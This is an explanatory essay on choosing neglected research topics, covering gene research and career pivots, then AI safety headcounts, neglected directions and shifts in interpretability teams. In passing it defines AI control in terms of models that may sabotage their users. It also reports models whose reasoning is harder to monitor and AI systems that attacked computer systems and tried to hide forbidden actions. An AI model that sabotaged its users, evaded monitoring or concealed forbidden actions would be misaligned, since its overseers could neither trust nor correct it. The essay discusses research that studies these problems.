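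Stoeger and colleagues measured promise separately from popularity, so they could show that some obscure topics are still promising, which answers half of the selection problem. Old technical obstacles no longer explain the neglect, since data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83 percent of the unstudied genes. A follow-up, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, traces the loss to the writing stage. Large experiments often identify little-studied genes, but researchers drop them when they write up the results. That looks like one of the "bad reasons" for neglect that 80,000 Hours recommends searching for.

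A randomly chosen unstudied gene is still less promising than a heavily studied one, because it is less likely to have a strong effect when researchers switch it off or to have a counterpart in fruit flies that would make it easier to study. A student should therefore look first for evidence that a subject is promising, and then at how many researchers already work on it. Wilson gave similar advice when he asked for a subject that "looks promising."

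Stoeger and colleagues warned that simply studying little-studied genes might not be very informative and could put junior scientists at greater career risk. Grants did little to offset that risk. Even the US National Institutes of Health's programs for exploratory and innovative research were about as concentrated on a few genes as the literature, in which 5 percent of genes account for half of the publications. Selection could explain part of any risk to junior scientists, for instance if less prestigious laboratories tend to work on obscure genes, but it may not explain all of it.

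### The price of moving

Wilson wanted students to train in a strong program and then move to a less crowded field. *The pivot penalty in research*, a 2025 *Nature* article by Ryan Hill and colleagues, uses 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015 to estimate how changing fields affects the impact of research. Impact fell steeply when scientists changed fields, according to *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, Academica's summary of the journal's editorial on the study. The penalty appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and it has grown over time.

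The pivot penalty also affects productive researchers, so it doesn't just reflect weaker scientists moving more. People may still move because their old line of work has dried up, or because an unfamiliar field looks easier than it is. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) raised other doubts, including that the rewards of a move may arrive on a different schedule and that the analysis used journals as a proxy for fields. The original study also concerns how far a scientist moves, regardless of how crowded the new field is. A biologist who switches from well-known ants to obscure ones has hardly pivoted, while one who leaves ants for cancer research faces the penalty and also enters a crowded field.

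If the penalty for changing fields comes from leaving behind expertise and contacts, students who move before they have built up much of either should mostly escape it. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications to PhD programs at one large public university. Applicants from another discipline had slightly lower undergraduate grades (about 3.53 against 3.61 on a four-point scale), so differences in outcomes could partly reflect weaker applicants rather than the move itself. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other background, an average-sized move was associated with a 5.3 percent lower chance of admission (0.8 percentage points off a base of 15 percent). Among those who enrolled, the movers' rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7 percent lower.

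The early movers published and were cited about as much as everyone else, so moving early may set a researcher back less than moving late. They were also no more likely to reach the top of their cohort. There is no reliable sign among them of the few spectacular successes that would justify taking a greater risk for a greater chance of eminence. However, the study covers only early publications, and becoming a world authority takes longer than a PhD.

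A recommendation letter from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. The estimate isn't statistically significant on the main measure of distance, though it is on the other two. The finding fits Wilson's insistence on mentors, except that the useful mentor here already works in the field the student wants to enter.

### Science's interest and the student's

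Wilson promised that choosing an uncrowded field would serve both science and the scientist. Suppose that twenty students each take on a little-studied gene, and one discovers how their gene causes a disease. Science may benefit greatly from the students' work, but the other nineteen have to apply for jobs with little to show.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race to publish a protein structure were only 2.6 percent less likely than the winners to publish their work, though the winners got more attention. Joining such a race can be a sensible choice for a young scientist who needs publications, even though science gains little from a second team solving the same protein in a hurry.

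AI may be widening the gap between the two interests. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a *Nature* study of 41 million papers by James Evans and colleagues, in which authors who wrote with AI published over three times as many articles and advanced faster in their careers. The tools also favored well-established fields over new ideas. Ambitious people may have been quicker to adopt AI, which could explain some of the career advantage.

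Foster and colleagues proposed separating job security from productivity early in a career and funding scientists instead of projects. *Nature*'s editorial likewise called for rewarding people who explore new fields. Such incentives would be unnecessary if exploring already benefited researchers as reliably as Wilson suggested. Wilson himself had similar job security through his fellowship and early tenure.

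## Choosing AI safety research by how few people do it

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Technical researchers study and modify the systems, while others work on policy, governance and advocacy. The whole field is tiny compared with molecular biology, but it contains dozens of research directions, and some have many times more people than others. A student who wants to follow Wilson's advice first has to find out which directions have few people.

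### Counting the researchers

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that about 600 people were doing technical AI safety research and 500 were doing non-technical work, 1,100 in all. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. McAleese listed every organization he could find, looked at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called "an intuitive guess."

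The guess is probably low. It leaves out people at AI companies who work on safety only part of the time, and a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought dozens of organizations were missing. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since the 2022 version, and suggested the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that part of the rise in the figures for past years came from a change of method.

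Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on different research directions. It puts more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" on iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of a model's behavior by training it on judgments of its outputs. It puts 10 to 50 on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge or abilities from a trained model.

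These figures conflict with McAleese's. If 500 of his 600 technical researchers worked on iterative alignment, at most 100 would be left for everything else, yet he lists about 120 in interpretability alone (the study of what happens inside a model). The two counts differ because they include different people. Arb Research included the post-training teams at AI companies, who turn a raw model into a usable product. McAleese included only people who work on safety full-time, and counted 85 of them across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So iterative alignment is either the most crowded direction in the field or a modest one, depending on whether teaching a chatbot to follow instructions counts as safety research.

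McAleese's list is also a poor guide to individual research directions because it gives each organization only one category. It puts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability, although Arb Research lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, including one that works on AI control. AI control looks for ways to get useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to sabotage its users. McAleese's control category contains 11 people, but Arb Research names five organizations that work on control, including three of the largest AI companies. A student who relied on McAleese's count might therefore mistake control for a nearly empty subject.

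No comparable count seems to exist for 2026. If technical AI safety has kept growing at the 21 percent a year that McAleese calculated, it now has about 730 people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the safety staff at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, sorted the projects and mentors at four training programs by theme. This shows where newcomers are heading, which may be more useful than a current headcount to a student who will finish training in two or three years.

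All these counts leave out AI agents, which now do some of the research. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5 percent of the staff at one leading AI company and less than 1 percent at another, "not counting the AIs." With agents and a large computing budget, ten people could crowd a subject that looks empty. Agents are probably most useful where a computer can check the answer, so headcounts are likely to be most misleading there.

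### Two searches for neglected work

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, applied the neglectedness idea to AI in a 2025 memo, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He named areas that AI safety usually leaves out, including AI character (how AI systems should behave), AI welfare, AI-driven persuasion, and the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. He argued that a person who goes into one of these areas will generally do more good than an additional technical safety researcher.

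His evidence was more about training and pay than headcounts. Technical safety has MATS and other fellowships for newcomers, but many of the areas on his list have almost nothing similar. Some employers pay a starting technical safety researcher around $1 million a year, including equity, while a public campaigner earns much less and gets "a lot more hate." This is a better argument than a low headcount because it helps show whether somebody else would do the work anyway, and technical jobs at that salary are likely to be filled.

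MacAskill admitted that his case might look very weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since preventing it would then be almost all that mattered. His list may also become outdated quickly. Anthropic already had a team working on AI character in 2025, according to Arb Research. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a large funder of AI safety to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic's *Alignment* page now lists developing an ideal persona for Claude as part of the alignment team's work. AI character may still be neglected outside Anthropic, where people could study it without a commercial interest in the answer.

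AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, had made a more systematic attempt in December 2023. It had been using its profits to develop brain–computer interfaces, and decided to look for neglected approaches to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One of the ten ideas it published was to work out how the brain produces empathy and other social behavior, and build similar mechanisms into AI. Others included using brain–computer interfaces to make human researchers more capable, and lobbying governments to pay for alignment research.

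AE Studio also tried to explain why these ideas were neglected. It suspected that researchers had ignored the brain's social mechanisms because they confused learning from neuroscience with assuming that AGI would resemble a brain. Most had also trained in mathematics or computer science and seen little recent cognitive science. Reasons like these are the right kind to look for, because neither implies that the idea is bad. But they are guesses from a company that already employed neuroscientists.

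Three years later, the results are modest. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, the entry on this work in Arb Research's review, estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on it and lists three papers. One is about "self-other overlap," which comes from the original idea about empathy. The other two are about the mechanics of language models and their reports of subjective experience.

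AE Studio still describes its strategy as taking "many shots on goal." It now also promotes GRAM, a method that confines dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that can be switched on or off. A US Defense Department marketplace has listed GRAM as "Awardable," which makes it eligible for a contract but doesn't show that it works. GRAM also resembles methods that Arb Research classifies as unlearning, so AE Studio's search for neglected ideas has led it toward a direction some people were already working on.

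### A hundred ideas at 1 percent each

A footnote in AE Studio's agenda gives a mathematical case for trying many neglected ideas. If each idea independently has a 1 percent chance of being crucial to solving alignment, the probability that none of 100 ideas is crucial is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. That leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one is.

The calculation is correct, but researchers have to pursue all 100 ideas for it to apply. A group that tries ten has only a 9.6 percent chance of including a crucial one. If it divides 15 people among the ten, each idea gets an average of 1.5 researchers, which may be too few to find out whether it works.

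AE Studio said that it assumed independence for simplicity, but many of the ideas could fail for the same reason, for instance if methods that work on today's models don't work on much more capable ones. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a shared problem makes every idea useless, and that otherwise each has a 2 percent chance of being crucial. Each idea still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one is crucial is lower than if the ideas were independent.

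| Ideas tried | Independent chances | Half the time, all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

A shared problem hardly matters to a group trying ten ideas, but it limits how much the whole field can gain by trying more.

AE Studio didn't compare this with joining a crowded direction, and a student choosing between the two needs that comparison. Suppose a crowded direction has 500 people, and each doubling of its size would raise the chance of solving alignment by 2 percentage points. One more person would then raise it by about 0.006 points. If a neglected idea needs five people to have a 1 percent chance of solving alignment, each contributes 0.2 points, or about 35 times as much.

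On these numbers the neglected idea comes out far ahead, but it would fall behind if its real chance of success were below about 1 in 3,500. Nobody knows how to tell a 1 percent idea from a 1-in-3,500 idea before trying it. The comparison depends almost entirely on the 1 percent, which AE Studio chose as an illustration. The arithmetic is a fair argument for the field as a whole to try many ideas, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a student should take up any one of them.

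### Time and teachers

A new research direction may take more years than are left before AI becomes very capable. Arb Research collected dates by which company leaders expected to fully automate AI research. One said mid-2027, another March 2028, and a third gave a range from 2028 to 2035. A student who starts a five-year PhD in fall 2027 will finish in 2032. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, is more cautious than the earliest forecast but says that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 can't be ruled out.

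AI itself may shorten the work. MacAskill expects that organizations will increasingly be able to pay for "AI labour" instead of recruiting people. A small group that has already worked out good questions and ways to check the answers could then expand very quickly. But everyone else could buy the same labour, and researchers in a crowded area with established tests might find it easier to use. MacAskill also sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI won't arrive within ten years, in which case it would probably arrive much later and slow research would have time to produce useful results.

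Finding a teacher may be a more immediate problem for a student. *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. A commenter disputed this for policy work but found it plausible for technical research. Another pointed out that most of the interesting or worrying behavior doesn't occur in small models, so outsiders who can't study the best models work in "hard-mode." MacAskill conceded that his neglected areas have few organizations or fellowships to take people in. He expected most people interested in them to pursue other careers for now and switch later.

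Wilson's answer was to train where the experts are and then leave, and this works fairly well in AI safety. Moving from interpretability to unlearning is a much smaller change than moving from biology to physics, so the penalty for changing fields may be small. People with experience in other fields may have less need of an AI safety mentor, as AE Studio hoped when it put its neuroscientists to work on alignment. A student without training or contacts is in a weaker position, and also faces the career risks of working on an unusual topic.

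### Empty for a good reason, or crowded for one

Agent foundations shows how hard it can be to interpret an empty field. It is the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them, and was developed and promoted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pioneer of AI safety. McAleese lists only 8 people working on it at active organizations. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* blamed the shortage of researchers on MIRI's decision to give up, which led many people to conclude that any similar approach was doomed. The commenter thought a serious solution to alignment still needs what agent foundations was trying to achieve.

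MIRI's researchers knew the subject well and had years to work on it, so their failure is evidence that the problem is very hard. But if hundreds of people stayed away because of this one organization's experience, their absence adds very little further evidence. A student could reasonably read what MIRI tried and look for an approach it missed.

Another good reason to avoid a direction is that success could do harm. AE Studio acknowledged that brain–computer interfaces might make malicious people more capable, or give AI systems information they could use to manipulate humans. It also looks for methods that make models both more capable and better aligned. Companies would be eager to adopt such methods, but using them could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. AE Studio's arithmetic also applies to the risk of harm. If each of 100 ideas has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster,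 there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does.

The risk is easier to accept when researchers can test an idea on a small scale and stop. AE Studio wrote that an alignment agenda isn't viable without a convincing plan for avoiding such harms. This gives students a reason to ask experienced people why they have stayed away, since one of them may have noticed a danger that nobody has published.

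A crowded research direction can still need more people. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. Models are still vulnerable to people who deliberately try to make them misbehave. If that is right, the 500 people working on iterative alignment haven't solved the problem, but one more person might not help much.

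It is also unclear how many people would be enough. McAleese used ChatGPT to estimate the size of some comparable projects, and got about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. If alignment needs an effort of that size, even its busiest directions may be too small, and spreading people over a hundred ideas could leave all of them with too few people. But McAleese also listed Newton's law of gravitation, which was the work of one person.

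### Easy problems and quick feedback

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth argued that alignment researchers similarly cluster on problems where progress is easy instead of those that stand in the way of safe AI. He had hoped that the field would settle on a shared framework and then advance much faster, but he wrote that this hope was "basically dead."

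Wentworth's argument gives a student a stronger reason to leave the crowd than diminishing returns do. Cotton-Barratt's model of research assumed that easy problems are as valuable on average as hard ones. If Wentworth is right, the easy problems in alignment are worth little, so even the first person to solve them adds little. Arb Research's review has a similar bias because, as Arb acknowledges, it mostly covers work on problems people already know how to write papers about. A student who uses it to find an uncrowded direction will probably choose one of those problems.

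But avoiding easy, popular problems doesn't necessarily lead to useful work, and a researcher who can't tell whether an idea is working may spend years on a mistake. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for quick feedback in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had been trying to reverse-engineer models, or work out in full how they produce their behavior. It switched to problems it thought were directly important for safety and suited to its skills, and began to measure its progress with experiments. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader Neel Nanda described using proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a problem researchers expect to face later.

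Proxy tasks don't fully answer Wentworth. A method might work well on current models but fail on a system that can hide its reasoning, so the team could be making rapid progress on the wrong test. Still, more ambitious work has a discouraging record. *Have we already lost?* lists several attempts to solve large parts of alignment rigorously and concludes that none has been a massive success. This is weaker evidence against small directions than it seems, because so little work has gone into them. Five people working for three years put in as much time as 500 people do in 11 days.

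A year after Google DeepMind's team changed course, Anthropic's made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

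The need for interpretability research had grown. Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wanted to know what they were "thinking" at the time. Interpretability was already one of the field's largest directions, but these problems made another interpretability researcher more valuable than before.

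A headcount would have missed this change, because people can stay on the same team, under the same label, while they stop working on their old subject. Fewer people now work on full reverse-engineering at two of the companies best equipped to do it, and a student who still believes in it might see the kind of opening Wilson recommended. Anthropic's team moved to other work that was urgent, which is weak evidence about the prospects of the old aim. Google DeepMind's team had also published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for splitting a model's activity into understandable parts. A student considering the subject would need to know whether those results count against the whole aim or only against that tool.
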